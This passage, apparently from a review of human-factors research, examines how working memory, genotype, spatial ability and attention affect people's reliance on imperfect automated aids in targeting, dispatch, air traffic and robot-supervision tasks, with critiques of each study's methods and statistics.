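| 80% reliable aid, wrong advice | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| 80% reliable aid, all trials | 89.9% | 87.6% |

The groups performed almost identically except when the advice was wrong. On those 40 trials, the low-activity group made between five and six mistakes on average, and the high-activity group made about ten. The low-activity group was also faster on these trials, so it was not more accurate because it took longer. Genotype was therefore mainly a moderator rather than a predictor, as those terms are used for traits.

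The low-activity group did slightly better with wrong advice than with no advice. This probably reflects practice, since everyone did the unaided trials first and wrong advice can hardly have helped. Practice would also make the aid look more beneficial than it was. Even so, there is no sign of a crossover, because both groups scored higher with the 80% reliable aid than without it, by 6.0 points in the low-activity group and 5.1 in the high-activity group. These figures give no reason to take the aid away from either group, unless mistakes caused by wrong advice were much more serious than other mistakes.

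When the advice was wrong, the low-activity group clicked the "Information" button more than twice as often as the high-activity group. When it was right, both groups clicked rarely and about equally often. A general habit of checking would have shown up on both kinds of trial, because people couldn't know beforehand which advice was wrong. They must have compared the recommendation with the map first and clicked when something looked odd. The groups therefore seem to have differed more in noticing a problem, or in following it up, than in how routinely they checked. The low-activity group also reported less trust in the unreliable aid, as one would expect from people who had caught more of its mistakes.

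The exact size of the difference is unclear because the published statistics are inconsistent. The direct comparison on wrong-advice trials implies a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations, while the paper's other tests of the same data imply at least 1.3. Even with the smaller gap, genotype would account for 12% of the variation in how these people handled wrong advice, whereas a common genetic variant usually explains well under 1% of the variation in a mental ability.

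Parasuraman and colleagues favoured working memory as the link between the gene and the behaviour, but they had no working memory scores for these 100 people and acknowledged that they could not test the idea. Working memory seems unlikely to account for the whole effect. A gap of 0.7 standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of about .35 between genotype and resistance to wrong advice. If the gene acted only through working memory, the correlation between gene and memory multiplied by the correlation between memory and resistance would have to equal .35. If the two were equal, each would be about .59, and few psychological traits correlate that strongly with a single gene or with a single aspect of performance. Working memory also does not easily explain why the groups did about equally well without the aid, when they had to compare the pairs for themselves and the demands on memory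 were presumably greatest.

The finding may be a false positive or greatly exaggerated. It comes from a candidate-gene study, in which researchers pick a gene whose biology seems relevant and compare people with different variants. Small studies of this kind have a poor record. In 2012, Christopher Chabris and colleagues tried to replicate published links between 12 gene variants and general intelligence in nearly 10,000 people. They expected 10 to 15 of their 32 tests to be significant if the links were real, but only one was. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves noted that pooled analyses had found only weak and inconsistent links between working memory and COMT, another gene that affects dopamine. Ancestry can also create spurious differences, because many variants are more common in some populations than in others, and those populations also differ in schooling and much else. The two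 groups had the same average age and nearly the same mix of men and women, but Parasuraman and colleagues did not report the participants' ancestry.

Parasuraman and colleagues asked for replication, preferably in larger samples, before anyone used genetic findings to select or train operators. But researchers can test without genetic data whether working memory protects people from wrong advice, by giving them a span test and then the same targeting task.

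## Targeting and dispatching tasks: when the aid is wrong, who is misled?

Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin (2017), in *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust*, ran almost exactly that test, using a targeting task much like the one in the genetic study. Pak's students at Clemson University used the same task, and later a civilian version, in their master's theses. The results conflict on whether a poor working memory makes people easier to mislead.

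### The targeting task

In Leidheiser's version, the job is again to find the friendly and enemy units closest together, but the map is a grid with only three of each. Meanwhile, a radio call sign in the corner of the screen changes every five seconds, and the person has to click a button whenever it is "Hunter-6".

The aid is a table next to the grid. In its information form, it lists the distances for all nine possible pairs, grouped by enemy unit. The shortest distance could be anywhere in the list, so the person has to read down it while remembering the lowest number so far. In its decision form, the table shows only the three closest pairs, with the best one at the top. If the aid is right, the person only needs to look at the first line.

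When the aid is wrong, the distances in the table are wrong. A person who searches the long list carefully then ends up with the wrong pair, while the short list puts a wrong pair at the top. The only way to avoid the error is to judge the distances by eye on the grid, which stays on the screen.

### Cadets, wrong advice and trust

Rovira and two colleagues found that people did better with a higher degree of automation when the aid was right and worse when it was wrong, especially if they had lower working memory. Textor (2020) reports in *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults’ Performance* that the participants were cadets and that the harm from wrong advice appeared at high workload. Working memory therefore moderated the effect of automation in this experiment, and the evidence is more direct than the genetic study's.

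Cadets with lower working memory also trusted the aid more. Similarly, in the genetic study, the group that caught more of the errors reported less trust. The cadets may have checked less because they trusted the aid, or they may have trusted it because they had missed its mistakes. Measuring trust before the aid has made any mistakes could separate these explanations.

In *The Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Trust*, Ku (2024) recorded people's trust before, during and after a period in which an aid failed. Ku wanted to know how trust recovers when the aid does nothing to repair it, since most technology can't apologise or explain itself. People with better attention control trusted the aid more before the failures. People with higher fluid intelligence recovered more trust afterwards, but working memory did not predict how far trust recovered.

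The results for attention control and for the cadets seem to conflict, because people with good attention control tend to have good working memory too. But someone who watches an aid closely will notice how reliable it is. Ability might therefore make trust follow the aid's record more closely, which could mean more trust when the aid is good and less when it is faulty. Greater recovery would fit that idea if Ku's aid had gone back to being right.

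Fluid intelligence and working memory overlap so much that a modest difference in how well Ku's tests measured them could determine which one reached significance. Ku's finding about recovery therefore does not show that fluid intelligence matters and working memory doesn't.

### Does declining memory explain older adults' dependence?

Working memory declines with age, so if a poor memory makes people easier to mislead, older adults should suffer more from wrong advice. Leidheiser recounts a 2005 experiment by Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa in which older adults depended more than younger ones on an imperfect aid for managing medication. Researchers have suggested that memory could be responsible, because older people may struggle to work out their own answer to compare with the aid's, or may forget its earlier failures and overestimate its reliability.

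Pak, McLaughlin and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of individual differences in working memory in older adults*, tested the explanation with two degrees of automation. Older adults did better with the higher degree when the aid was right, but its failures harmed them no more than failures of the lower degree did, so they showed only the beneficial half of the lumberjack pattern. Those with better working memory did better when the aid was right, but all of them performed poorly when it was wrong, regardless of working memory.

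This is nearly the reverse of the result for the cadets, whose working memory mattered most when the aid was wrong. One possible reason is that using the table takes memory even when the table is right, particularly if the person has to search nine distances. A good memory would help with that search, but it wouldn't help anyone notice that the distances were false.

Leidheiser's thesis compared 42 adults aged 65 to 75 with 40 students. Each person made 160 choices, half with each form of the aid, and the aid was wrong on a fifth of them. Leidheiser also co-wrote the paper on older adults, and both experiments used the same two forms of aid at a constant, low workload. The thesis and the paper may well describe the same older people, in which case they should count as one piece of evidence.

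| Correct choices | Students | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Information aid, right | 63% | 62% |
| Information aid, wrong | 40% | 39% |
| Decision aid, right | 80% | 73% |
| Decision aid, wrong | 44% | 44% |

The students scored much higher on operation span, averaging 38 out of 75 compared with 23 for the older adults, but the two age groups did not differ reliably in accuracy. The older adults also scored higher on a questionnaire about relying on automation, but behaved no differently from the students.

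The time limit favoured the older adults, who had 20 seconds for each choice while the students had ten. The older adults took 10.2 seconds on average, so they would have run out of time on many trials under the students' limit. They were also unusually well educated, as half of them had a master's degree or a doctorate. The thesis shows that highly educated older adults can do as well as students when they have twice as long, but it is hard to say how they would have done in ten seconds.

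Among the older adults, span predicted accuracy with both aids. It explained 18% of the variation in accuracy with the information aid and 11% with the decision aid, and Leidheiser took this to confirm that the information aid demanded more memory. But the fitted lines had the same slope, with an extra ten points of span going with about four more percentage points of accuracy, so there is little sign that span mattered more with one aid than with the other. Among the students, span did not significantly predict accuracy with either aid.

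Leidheiser then tested whether span was linked to complacency. There was no record of where participants looked, so Leidheiser inferred complacency from a score equal to each person's accuracy with right advice minus their accuracy with wrong advice, plus a similar difference in response times. For the decision aid, span explained only about 1% of the variation in this score after accounting for age. People with better memories tended to score as slightly more complacent.

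That score is a poor measure of complacency. Someone who improves from 60% to 90% when the table is right, and does no worse when it is wrong, gets a higher score just for making better use of good advice. The same problem undermines the thesis's conclusion that people were more complacent with the decision aid. The gap between performance with right and wrong advice was wider with the decision aid only because right advice helped more. When the advice was wrong, people did no worse with the decision aid than with the information aid.

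Accuracy with wrong advice is more informative on its own. Each person had about 16 wrong trials with each form of aid. If all the older adults had been equally good at these trials, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points in their scores. With the decision aid, the standard deviation was 31 points. Some older adults were consistently much easier to mislead than others, or much worse at judging distances by eye. If Pak and colleagues are right, working memory did not explain these differences.

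These experiments don't support the idea that declining memory makes older adults depend on automation. They are a weak test of it, though, because the older adults showed no more dependence than the younger ones, so there was no age difference for memory to explain. In a 2011 experiment, McBride, Rogers and Fisk did find age differences when people had to search a display by hand while responding to an automated alert. There is also evidence that older adults take longer to adjust to an aid's reliability but eventually catch up. Averaging over 160 trials, as Leidheiser did, could hide such a difference.

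Pak and colleagues recommended that designers make it clear to older users whether an aid is correct, and help them recover when it isn't. Their results support this advice better than they support sorting older users by memory, because those with good memories also needed the help.

### Dispatching taxis

Textor thought the older adults might not have shown the lumberjack pattern because their aid did too little, the workload was too low, or civilians found the military setting strange. In the new experiment, Textor replaced the friendly and enemy units with taxis and customers. There were three of each at low workload, as before, and six of each at high workload, which raised the number of possible pairs from nine to 36. Textor also added a third form of aid, which recommended a single pair.

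The participants were 43 students and 40 older adults. Each had 300 trials, and the aid was wrong on 60 of them. The age groups did not differ reliably in accuracy, so the figures below combine them. The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by how often the aid was right and wrong.

| Correct choices at low workload | Aid right | Aid wrong | Average at 80% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
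| List of all pairs | 69% | 73% | 70% |
| Three best pairs | 78% | 75% | 77% |
| Single best pair | 88% | 64% | 83% |

The lumberjack pattern appeared this time, but only the aid that made a single recommendation caused harm. The list of all pairs seems to have hardly influenced people, since they did as well with false distances as with true ones, probably because they were looking at the map.

Accuracy was lower at high workload, and the degree of automation made little difference whether the aid was right or wrong. This contradicts the earlier results, in which wrong advice hurt the cadets' performance especially at high workload. Textor suggests that 36 pairs were too many for these participants, and that cadets may have been more comfortable with a military task.

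Span was related to performance only among the students. The correlations were .32 at high workload, .30 with the three best pairs and .34 with the single best pair, all just large enough to be significant. With five such correlations for each age group, one or two could easily be due to chance. The correlations also combine trials on which the aid was right with trials on which it was wrong, so they don't show that span protected anyone from bad advice.

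In the targeting task, span predicted accuracy among the older adults but not the students, the reverse of the pattern in the taxi task. Chance alone could explain this difference. In a group of about 40 people, a correlation has to reach roughly .30 to be significant. If the true correlation were .30 in all four groups, each group would have about an even chance of producing a significant result, and two significant results out of four would be the most likely outcome.

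Because the older adults had lower spans but were not hurt more by wrong advice, Textor suspected that something other than working memory causes the lumberjack pattern, and later turned to attention control. The argument has a gap, which the thesis partly acknowledges. The older adults averaged more than nine seconds per choice, while the students averaged about five and a half, and in seven of the 12 conditions the older adults responded to significantly fewer call signs. They may have matched the students' accuracy by taking more time and neglecting the other job, options that many real operators don't have.

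### Why the results differ

Leidheiser favoured the difficulty of checking as the explanation. With only nine pairs and the grid always visible, participants could do the task without the aid, so even someone with a poor memory could check it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* provides some independent support for this. People classifying shapes sought an aid's help more on difficult trials, and it influenced them more on those trials, although it could hinder them when it was unreliable.

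But if difficulty were all that mattered, raising the number of pairs to 36 in the taxi experiment should have produced the cadets' result. Perhaps working memory matters most at an intermediate difficulty, where people with good memories can still check the aid and people with poor ones can't. It would matter less in an easier task, where everyone could check, or a harder one, where nobody could. To test this, researchers would need to increase the number of pairs in several steps and see whether the effect of span rises and then falls. Without such an experiment, the idea can fit almost any result.

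Frequent failures may also have prevented complacency from developing. In both theses, the aid was right 80% of the time and participants were told it was imperfect. In the targeting task, each block of 20 trials contained four failures, none of them before the tenth trial. From then on, the aid was right on only seven of 11 trials, or 64%. Leidheiser chose 80% because people tend to depend on an aid only if it is right more than about 70% of the time, but the aid fell below that threshold in the second half of each block. Participants also completed eight such blocks, so they could have learned when to be suspicious. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether memory helps an operator whose aid fails once a month.

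Accuracy also does not reveal whether people checked, as the space capsule experiment showed. Span could therefore be linked to accuracy among the cadets without being linked to checking. Eye tracking would help, as would the simpler step of recording which wrong pair people chose. Both theses scored only whether a choice was right, but someone who picks the pair that the aid wrongly recommended has probably been misled, while someone who picks a different wrong pair has probably just misjudged the map.

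Neither thesis included trials without an aid, as both researchers acknowledge, so when students got 40% right with a false list, it is unclear how much of that result was due to the list. The unaided scores from the genetic study can't settle this, because the maps and the other demands on people were different.

The range of ability may explain part of the difference between the two groups of students. Leidheiser excluded two students whose span scores were more than two standard deviations below the mean, reasoning that they couldn't have been doing both parts of the test. This is a reasonable precaution, but it may also have removed the people whom a poor memory should make easiest to mislead. Span scores had a standard deviation of 14 among the remaining students, compared with 19 among Textor's. A correlation of .32 in Textor's group would shrink to about .24 in Leidheiser's, which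 is too low to be significant with 40 people. Among the older adults, the spread of scores was similar in the two experiments, so it can't explain the difference between the two older groups.

Small samples are probably the main reason for the inconsistency. Textor calculated that 53 participants would be enough to detect a large effect (a difference of one standard deviation between two groups), but the effects of span are likely to be much smaller. Leidheiser's 82 participants gave about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .30 with complacency, but the study would have missed a correlation of .20 more than half the time. Leidheiser's null result is still hard to reconcile with more than a weak tendency for low-span people to score higher on complacency, at least as the thesis measured it, because the slight trend ran in the opposite direction.

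### Should people with poor memories get the simpler aid?

The taxi figures suggest that people with low spans would still do better with a single recommendation than with a list of distances from which to decide for themselves, even if the cadets' result is right and wrong recommendations harm them most. At low workload, the recommendation raised accuracy by 18 percentage points over the list when it was right and lowered it by 9 when it was wrong. At 80% reliability, the two aids would give equal accuracy overall only if wrong recommendations lowered it by 73 points. Accuracy with a false list was 73%, so a person with average scores on everything else would have to follow every wrong recommendation for the list to be as good.

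People with poor memories might also gain more than average from a correct recommendation, because they don't have to search the list. That would make the list an even worse choice for them.

The case for giving operators different aids is stronger if some mistakes are much more serious than others. With the average figures, the list is better only when a point lost to wrong advice counts more than about eight times as much as a point gained from right advice. If wrong advice hurt low-span operators twice as much as the average person, their threshold would be about four. Between those two values, low-span operators would do better with the list and average operators with the recommendation. Wrong advice could plausibly matter that much in targeting, where an operator might fire on the wrong unit, but not in taxi dispatch.

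## Air traffic and flight monitoring: learning to use the aid and catching a second failure

In the taxi task, each choice took a few seconds and had no effect on the next. An air traffic controller's decisions have longer-lasting effects, since an aircraft sent to a new altitude can be in another's way minutes later. Controllers spend years learning the job, and using an aid may require different abilities as they improve. Meike Jipp, a researcher at the German Aerospace Center, studied whether the abilities that matter change with practice, and whether they matter more when one failure follows another.

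### Sixteen trials with an aid

In *Expertise Development With Different Types of Automation*, Jipp had 61 novices control simulated air traffic with information automation and decision automation, and recorded their performance over 16 trials. The novices also took standard tests of working memory capacity and information-processing ability, which Jipp argues is close to the ability to reason about the task.

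Jipp expected information automation to slow learning because it gives learners additional feedback to process, which takes up working memory and may leave them less able to reason about what they are doing. For example, if an aid draws the projected path of every aircraft, the learner can see that two paths will cross, but has to remember this, along with both aircraft's heights and speeds, while working out what to do.

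Jipp thought decision automation might speed up learning by stimulating reasoning. A learner who sees a recommendation to send one aircraft lower may wonder why that aircraft and not the other. Working this out would be hard at first, so information-processing ability should matter most in the early trials.

Performance improved with practice and was better with decision automation. How much each ability mattered depended on the type of aid and the stage of learning. With information automation alone, demands on working memory increased in later trials. With decision automation, demands on information-processing ability were greater at the beginning, as Jipp had predicted.

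The result for decision automation fits a theory of learning that the psychologist Phillip Ackerman proposed in the 1980s, in which general mental ability matters most when a task is new and less as the skill becomes routine. The result for information automation is the opposite. Perhaps beginners ignored much of the extra information and had to remember it only once they learned to use it. Air traffic also never becomes entirely routine, because the aircraft are in different places each time.

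Jipp describes these results in terms of load, but inferred the load from how test scores related to performance. A stronger relation doesn't necessarily mean a heavier load. If nearly everyone controls traffic badly at first, a good memory can't make much visible difference, and the relation will strengthen as some people improve and others don't. That alone wouldn't explain why the two types of aid produced different patterns, though it could have contributed if beginners found one of them harder to use.

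It is also unclear how much of the improvement in performance with decision automation reflects better learning, since the aid does part of the task. Trials without the aid, like those at the end of the space capsule experiment, would show how much Jipp's learners could do on their own.

If the pattern is real, the length of an experiment can determine its conclusion. Researchers might find that working memory hardly matters if they give people information automation for a single short session, but that it matters a lot if they continue for 16 trials. In most of the experiments on air defence and targeting, researchers reported averages over whole sessions, which would hide such a change.

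People did better with decision automation on average, so the obvious policy is to give it to everyone from the start. Starting trainees with poor working memory on information automation and switching them to decision automation later would make sense only if some trainees did better with information automation in the early trials but not in later ones.

### Who gains from more automation?

Jipp and Ackerman (2016), in *The impact of higher levels of automation on performance and situation awareness*, tested 60 people for the same two abilities and had them repeatedly control simulated air traffic. The researchers varied how much the automation did to analyse information and select decisions. As the automation did more, performance improved but situation awareness declined, which is part of the lumberjack pattern.

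Researchers often measure situation awareness by asking questions about the traffic. For instance, Greenwell-Barnden, Bender and colleagues asked which of four aircraft was at the same flight level as aircraft SQ48 in a later air traffic experiment on multitasking ability (*One size fits one*, 2019). A controller who has been leaving decisions to an aid may not know the answer.

Higher ability scores predicted better performance and situation awareness. Ability also moderated the effect of automation. According to Jipp and Ackerman, people with high scores benefited from higher levels of automation, while those with low scores "suffered". That sounds like a crossover interaction, which would be a reason to give less automation to the people who find the job hardest.

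The strength of the case depends on what got worse. If low scorers controlled traffic worse when the automation did more, the lines for performance cross. Average performance could still improve if high scorers gained more than low scorers lost. These invented figures show how average performance could improve while average situation awareness fell.

| Invented figures | Performance, less automation | Performance, more automation | Situation awareness, less automation | Situation awareness, more automation |
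|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 70 | 85 | 75 | 77 |
| Low scorers | 60 | 55 | 65 | 55 |
| Average | 65 | 70 | 70 | 66 |

But low scorers could also fairly be said to have suffered if their performance had risen from 60 to 62 while their situation awareness fell by the same ten points. More automation would then improve everyone's routine performance, and the question would be how much the loss of awareness matters.

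Either way, the finding differs from the taxi experiment, which gave little sign that people with low spans needed a simpler aid. The complexity of the job may explain the difference. A dispatcher can accept "taxi 2 to customer 3" without understanding how the aid chose it, but a controller has to know what the automation has already done with each aircraft to make sense of the rest of the traffic. *Game-based situation awareness training for child and adult cyclists* reports that Jipp and Ackerman interpreted their results to mean that working memory matters when a task requires highly complex mental models. More automation could add to that complexity for someone who has to keep track of what it is doing.

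It is less clear which of the two abilities was responsible. Jipp and Ackerman summarise the results for both together, and working memory overlaps so much with reasoning that a sample of 60 is too small to separate their effects confidently.

It is also unclear whether people with high working memory capacity gain more from information automation in particular. Greenwell-Barnden and colleagues seem to cite Jipp and Ackerman for this link, but Jipp and Ackerman mainly found that people high on both abilities benefited from higher levels of automation, including automation that selects decisions. Jipp's study of learning provides closer support, because working memory became more important in later trials with information automation alone. But people with good working memory may have made better use of the extra information, or people with poor working memory may have found it a burden. Comparing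 both groups with people working unaided would show which explanation is right.

The two studies may well also report different analyses of largely the same people, since they used the same kind of task, measured the same two abilities, and had 61 and 60 participants.

### When a second failure follows the first

In cognitive lock-up, a person occupied with one failure is slow to respond to a second. Moray and Rotenberg described it in 1989 after asking people to supervise a simulated heating and water system with four parts. When a second part failed before people had time to deal with the first fault, they took much longer to turn to the second fault than they had to turn to the first. Moray and Rotenberg blamed people's limited capacity to process information, which would give working memory an obvious role.

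*Reaction times to consecutive automation failures* (Jipp, 2016) tested whether working memory and sustained attention, the ability to stay alert over a long period, explain why some people are more prone to lock-up. Eighty-five people monitored automated aircraft functions, and Jipp varied whether a second failure followed the first. According to a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, *Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016), the participants were students aged 18 to 39 who watched displays similar to those in an Airbus A320. The autopilot failed first, followed by one of three engines.

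Participants reacted more slowly to the second failure than to the first. Those with better working memory and sustained attention reacted slightly faster to the first failure and had a larger advantage on the second. A test with only one failure would therefore have made these abilities look less important than they were.

Jipp's measure of working memory included mental flexibility, which makes the result harder to interpret. Remembering the state of the autopilot while looking at the engines is a different skill from being willing to leave the autopilot alone for a moment. Sustained attention might also help, by making the person more likely to notice the engine warning at all. A slow reaction could result from a weakness in any of these, and each would need a different remedy.

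The growing advantage also has a simpler possible explanation. Suppose the second failure begins ten seconds after the first, and nobody turns to it until they finish with the first. One person reacts to the first failure after three seconds and finishes dealing with it after 20. Another reacts after four seconds and finishes after 26. The first person gets to the second failure ten seconds after it begins, and the other gets to it after 16. The faster person's advantage has grown from one second to six, even though both were equally locked onto the first failure. To rule this out, researchers would need to record whether people switched before finishing with the first failure, and how long they took to switch after finishing.

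If the autopilot always failed before the engine, some of the delay may have arisen because engine failures were harder to notice or deal with, rather than because they came second. Reversing the order for half the participants would separate these two effects.

These explanations weaken the claim that working memory has a special role in switching between failures. The advantage is still useful, because a quick response to a failed engine helps whether the pilot resisted lock-up or just finished the previous job sooner.

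### Lock-up as a decision

Some researchers attribute cognitive lockup to how people decide what to do next, rather than to running out of mental capacity. *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots* (Singh, 2025) describes a model from the HUMAN project, which studied errors in cockpit design. In the model, a pilot switches tasks only when the new task's priority exceeds the current one's by a set amount, the task-switch cost. If watching a thunderstorm has a priority of 5 and the switch cost is 2, the pilot will not deal with an engine failure until its priority reaches 7. The pilot knows about the failure the whole time, so a better memory for the warning would not help.

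An experiment on simulated firefighting, which Singh also reviews, supports the idea that people are reluctant to abandon a job they have nearly finished. Participants chose between continuing to fight one fire and switching to a more urgent one, and they were much more likely to continue when the first was almost out. The effect of time pressure is less clear. Singh writes in one place that it increased lock-up significantly and in another that it did not do so on its own. Lock-up became less common on later attempts, as people learned to put the urgent fire first.

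Given that improvement, lock-up may not be a fixed weakness of people with low ability. If a few attempts can reduce it, the advantage of a good working memory might also shrink with practice. Jipp's result could still hold for unexpected failures, which operators can't rehearse exactly.

In 1972, the crew of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 were so occupied with a faulty landing gear indicator that they didn't notice they were losing height, and the aircraft crashed. Singh notes that this may be a better example of distraction than of lock-up, because the crew didn't detect the second problem. An alarm that is hard to miss could help such a crew, but it would help less if a pilot had seen the alarm and was finishing something else first.

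Jipp suggests automation that ranks failures by importance and communicates the ranking, as well as selecting operators and training their working memory, flexibility and sustained attention. The ranking seems the most promising, because it could help all operators without testing them. Training working memory is more doubtful, because a 2016 pooled analysis by Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme found that it improves performance on similar memory tasks but has little effect on other abilities. Operators would probably benefit more from practising how to switch between failures.

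The experiment gives no reason to assign different automation to different people. Jipp varied the failures rather than the aid, so the results can't show that people with poor working memory would do better with a different aid. The case for selecting people by ability is stronger, but it depends on whether the advantage found among students would remain after professional training.

### From students to professionals

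Working memory capacity may matter less as people gain experience. *Memory Processes of Flight Situation Awareness* reports tests of pilots' working memory capacity and their "long-term working memory", the skill of storing familiar kinds of information in long-term memory so that they can retrieve it quickly. Both predicted situation awareness, but their importance varied with expertise, and spatial working memory capacity was most predictive among novices. An experienced pilot who recognises a familiar pattern of traffic has less to hold in mind than a beginner who sees eight separate aircraft.

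Sixteen trials are enough to show that students improve, but too few to train them as controllers. The growing importance of working memory with information automation might be temporary, perhaps lasting from when learners discover what the display can do until using it becomes a habit. Following trainees through a real course would show whether the effect lasts.

Sample size is also a problem. Jipp's studies were larger than many in this field, but Jipp was testing for more complicated effects, such as a correlation that grows over the trials with one aid but not with the other. With about 60 participants and two overlapping abilities, the general finding that ability matters is more credible than the detailed findings about which ability matters when.

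Finding enough professionals would be difficult. *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup* describes an experiment that measured how long 16 pilots in a realistic flight simulator took to start on a new, high-priority task. Sixteen people can be enough to compare conditions when each person experiences all of them. But in a group that small, the correlation between a trait and the delay would have to reach about .50 to be statistically significant, and few ability tests predict performance that well even among novices.

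## Spatial ability and the control of robot teams

Someone supervising a team of ground robots has to match several camera views, all facing different ways, to one map. Spatial ability should therefore matter more in this job than in monitoring an autopilot. Much of the evidence comes from the US Army Research Laboratory, where Jessie Chen, Michael Barnes and their colleagues developed RoboLeader, a software agent that helps one operator manage several robots.

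### RoboLeader and the operator's other jobs

*RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010) describes the first version of RoboLeader. The robots start on planned routes, which RoboLeader revises when circumstances change. If an area is blocked or hostile, RoboLeader plots a path closely around it and back to the original route, so that the robot still covers most of the ground it was meant to search. If a new area becomes urgent, RoboLeader diverts a robot there and then sends it on to its old destination.

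To plot a path, RoboLeader compares the intersections next to the starting point, picks the one closest to the destination in a straight line, and repeats this from there. The result is not always the shortest route, because a street that heads the right way may lead to a detour. The operator sees the proposed route and can accept or change it. RoboLeader is therefore decision automation, and the operator has some reason to check its proposals.

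Each scenario lasted about half an hour and included six events that required a new route. The operator also had to find ten insurgents and ten improvised bombs in the robots' video, without help from RoboLeader. The video feeds appeared as thumbnails, which the operator clicked to enlarge. Civilians and friendly soldiers made the targets harder to pick out. Five times per scenario, the screen went blank and the operator answered a question that tested situation awareness, such as which robot was closest to a certain area.

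### Four robots or eight

Thirty people supervised four robots in one scenario and eight in another. Half of the participants had RoboLeader, and the other half replanned the routes themselves.

| Average per scenario | Four robots | Eight robots |
|---|---|---|
| Insurgents found, no RoboLeader | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Insurgents found, with RoboLeader | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Bombs found, no RoboLeader | 8.3 | 7.3 |
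| Bombs found, with RoboLeader | 8.4 | 7.0 |

People found fewer targets and had worse situation awareness with eight robots than with four. RoboLeader did not reliably affect either measure, but it shortened the average mission from 23.8 minutes to 20.7.

Chen and colleagues combined each person's scores on the cube comparison and spatial orientation tests. People with higher combined scores found more insurgents and more bombs. The published statistics correspond to correlations of about .45 and .54, although these estimates are rough because the sample was only 30 people. Spatial ability predicted performance both with and without RoboLeader. RoboLeader seemed to help high scorers slightly more than low scorers at finding bombs, but this interaction was not significant (*p* = .12).

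Perceived attentional control did not predict how many targets people found. People who rated their attentional control highly reported a lower workload, but both measures are self-ratings.

The group with RoboLeader opened fewer thumbnails, which the researchers interpreted as complacency. This seems doubtful because the thumbnails were for finding targets, which RoboLeader did not do, so opening fewer of them does not mean that the group failed to check its advice. The group also finished sooner and had fewer routes to work out, and the number of clicks did not correlate significantly with the number of targets found.

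People with high spatial ability had no advantage in the next experiment. In a second report with the main title *RoboLeader*, Chen, Barnes and Qu (2011) had 28 people use four robots to corner a moving truck while looking for insurgents in the video. On average, 63% of people trapped the truck when they set every waypoint by hand, compared with 89% when RoboLeader helped. Neither spatial ability nor perceived attentional control affected how well they trapped the truck or how many insurgents they found.

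If the true correlations were as large as in the first experiment, an experiment with 28 people would have had roughly a 70 to 85% chance of detecting them. The researchers suggest that the truck, which moved at about three miles an hour, was too easy to catch. But that doesn't explain the result for insurgents. People found fewer than two-thirds of them, so those with high spatial ability had plenty of room to do better. Perhaps the sample had a narrower range of spatial ability, since 25 of the 28 were men and the average age was 21. The first experiment may also have exaggerated the correlations.

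### False alarms and misses

An aid that warns of danger can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. Designers can usually make one error rarer and the other more common by changing how much evidence triggers an alert. An aid that errs mostly by raising false alarms is called false-alarm-prone, and one that errs mostly by missing dangers is called miss-prone.

Researchers disagree about whether false alarms or misses are worse. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of alerts for pilots, found that with more false alerts, pilots complied less with the alerts but did better on their other task. It concluded that miss-prone systems are costly. A 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that false alarms harmed performance on the aided task more than misses did, and harmed performance on the other task at least as much.

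Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, suspected that these effects might depend on the operator. They had 24 students act as the gunner in a simulated army vehicle while also operating a robot. An aid indicated the direction of hostile targets with a vibration at the waist and a red dot on the screen. The aid was prone to false alarms for half the students and to misses for the other half.

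| Events per scenario | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, target present | 10 | 2 |
| Alert, no target | 8 | 0 |
| No alert, target present | 0 | 8 |
| No alert, no target | 2 | 10 |

Both versions of the aid were right on 12 of 20 occasions (60%), but someone who followed every alert and did no other searching could find all ten targets with the false-alarm-prone version and only two with the miss-prone one.

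The robot task came in three forms. In the easiest, the robot drove itself and the student watched its video. In the second, the student also examined still images from the robot. In the third, the student drove the robot with a joystick. A recorded voice asked a question every 33 seconds throughout.

Students with higher spatial ability found more hostile targets. Students with low scores on the questionnaire about perceived attentional control found more targets with the false-alarm-prone aid, while those with high scores found more with the miss-prone aid. The same pattern appeared in the robot task. If this pattern is real, designers might want to set alert thresholds differently for different operators.

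Chen and Terrence think the low scorers did what the aid indicated, which worked well when it flagged every target and badly when it flagged only two. The high scorers seem to have ignored many of the alerts from the false-alarm-prone aid and searched for targets themselves when they had the miss-prone one. The researchers suggest that people who are confident in their ability to handle several tasks at once rely on themselves rather than on an aid. That is plausible, since the questionnaire measures what people believe about their attention. However, the two groups did not differ in how much they said they trusted the aid.

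The crossover could easily be due to chance. The published statistics imply that the analysis divided the students by aid, spatial ability and attentional control, which makes eight groups with an average of three people each. Each student also used only one version of the aid. If the few high scorers who got the false-alarm-prone version happened to be poor at both gunnery and the robot task, the crossover would have appeared in both. The report lists a third interaction, for spotting civilians, as significant, but its reported statistic corresponds to a *p*-value of about .08.

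Everyone in this experiment worked with an aid, so it can't show whether either version was better than having no aid. Chen and Terrence cite a review that put the break-even point at about 70% reliability, so an aid that was 60% reliable may have been no better.

Spatial ability also correlated .51 with a preference for the vibrations over the red dots. Chen and Terrence suggest building visual cues into the scene itself for people with low spatial ability. But a preference doesn't show which display would help a person perform better, as Pashler and colleagues found with learning styles. Chen and Terrence (2009) is the journal version of the same experiment.

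Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011) then made RoboLeader itself unreliable in *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*. Its recommendations to an operator with four robots were prone to either false alarms or misses, and were right either 60% or 90% of the time. People with higher spatial ability did better at finding targets and editing routes, the two tasks that required the most visual scanning. Attentional control mattered more for the secondary tasks of communicating and monitoring gauges. Participants rated their own attentional control, according to a technical report by the same researchers, *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*. These papers do not list the crossover from the gunnery experiment among their main findings.

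Chen, Barnes and Qu reported that RoboLeader's misses did more harm than its false alarms when people were trying to find a safe route. This makes sense because an operator can check an unnecessary proposal against the map, but has to notice the obstacle unprompted when RoboLeader proposes nothing.

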